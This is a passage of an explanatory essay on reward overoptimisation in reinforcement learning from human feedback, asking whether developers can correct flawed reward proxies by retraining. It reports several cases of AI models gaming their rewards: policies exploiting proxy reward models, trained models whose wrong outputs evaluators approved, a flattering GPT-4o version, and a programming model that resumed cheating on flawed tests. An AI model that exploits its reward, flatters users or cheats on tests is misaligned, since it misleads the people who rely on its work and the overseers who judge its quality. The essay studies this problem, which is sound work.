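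Restarting discards what the policy had learned and limits what later rounds can add, but continuing from the previous policy was worse. When Wolf and colleagues did that with a sample of the comparisons from all rounds, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models were newer. A better proxy therefore doesn't automatically fix a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters worked better on average but couldn't fix the most badly overoptimised runs.

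### Can developers correct proxies as they go?

The optimistic reading of these experiments is that developers don't have to optimise one fixed proxy until it breaks, because they can watch their models, collect new judgements, correct the reward and train again. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and anyone who read the collapsed summaries in Stiennon's experiment could see that something had gone wrong. On this view, the steep declines reported in the literature show what would happen if developers stopped monitoring their models and correcting the reward.

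That is a fair criticism of extrapolating from a fixed proxy, and the second and third rounds of Wolf's experiment support it. But the new labels in that experiment came from the gold model, which was right by definition. In practice, labels come from people, and new comparisons cannot remove a mistake that the raters make, as happened with the robot hand.

If raters prefer an exploit to a good response 60 per cent of the time because it looks better, a Bradley–Terry reward model will learn to score the exploit 0.41 higher. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't remove the gap. If the raters had the time or tools to recognise the exploit and preferred the good response 95 per cent of the time, the model would learn to score the exploit 2.9 lower. The first case is plausible, since Wen's evaluators approved between 48 and 70 per cent of the trained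 models' wrong outputs.

A correction also has to be made early enough, and its effect has to last. OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal OpenAI system for months before the company noticed, and Beigi's programming model went back to cheating soon after the flawed tests returned.
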